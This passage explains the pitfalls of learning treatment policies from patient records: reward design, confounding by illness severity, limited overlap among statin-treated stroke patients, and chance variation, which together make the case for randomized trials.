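In all these systems the patient's broad condition is already established, so there is no diagnosis for a coupled reward to depend on. A future policy that both diagnosed and treated patients could be given credit for survival only after a correct diagnosis. It would then get no credit for patients who survived a misdiagnosis by luck. But among patients with a correctly diagnosed aortic dissection, those who arrive in shock would still die more often, so the reward would reflect how sick the patient was.

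The diagnosis is more useful as part of the patient's description. A clot-dissolving drug that helps in a heart attack and harms in a dissection would look like a mediocre treatment for chest pain if the description left out the diagnosis. Including it lets the policy distinguish the two cases. But designers cannot restrict training to patients with a confirmed diagnosis, because some patients with a dissection die before the scan, and leaving them out would make slow treatment look safer than it is.

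Adjusting for severity removes the error in the invented example, provided severity is measured before treatment. A score taken afterwards may have improved because the treatment worked, so adjusting for it would hide the benefit. Adjustment cannot account for what doctors saw but never wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked.

Adjustment also cannot make up for a lack of similar patients who were treated differently. In the stroke registry, 90% of patients received statins, and only 22% of patients had a predicted probability of treatment between 10% and 90%. For most of the others, the records contain few similar patients who did not receive statins.

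Chance affects outcomes even when the treated and untreated groups match perfectly. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40%, and we compare one treated patient with one untreated patient. Only the treated patient survives 30% of the time, only the untreated patient survives 20% of the time, and both survive or both die in the other half of cases. Learning from these outcomes therefore takes many patients. A randomized trial would also balance unrecorded differences in severity between the groups. Rhee recommends trials that analyse severe and mild strokes separately, because the estimated benefit was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes.
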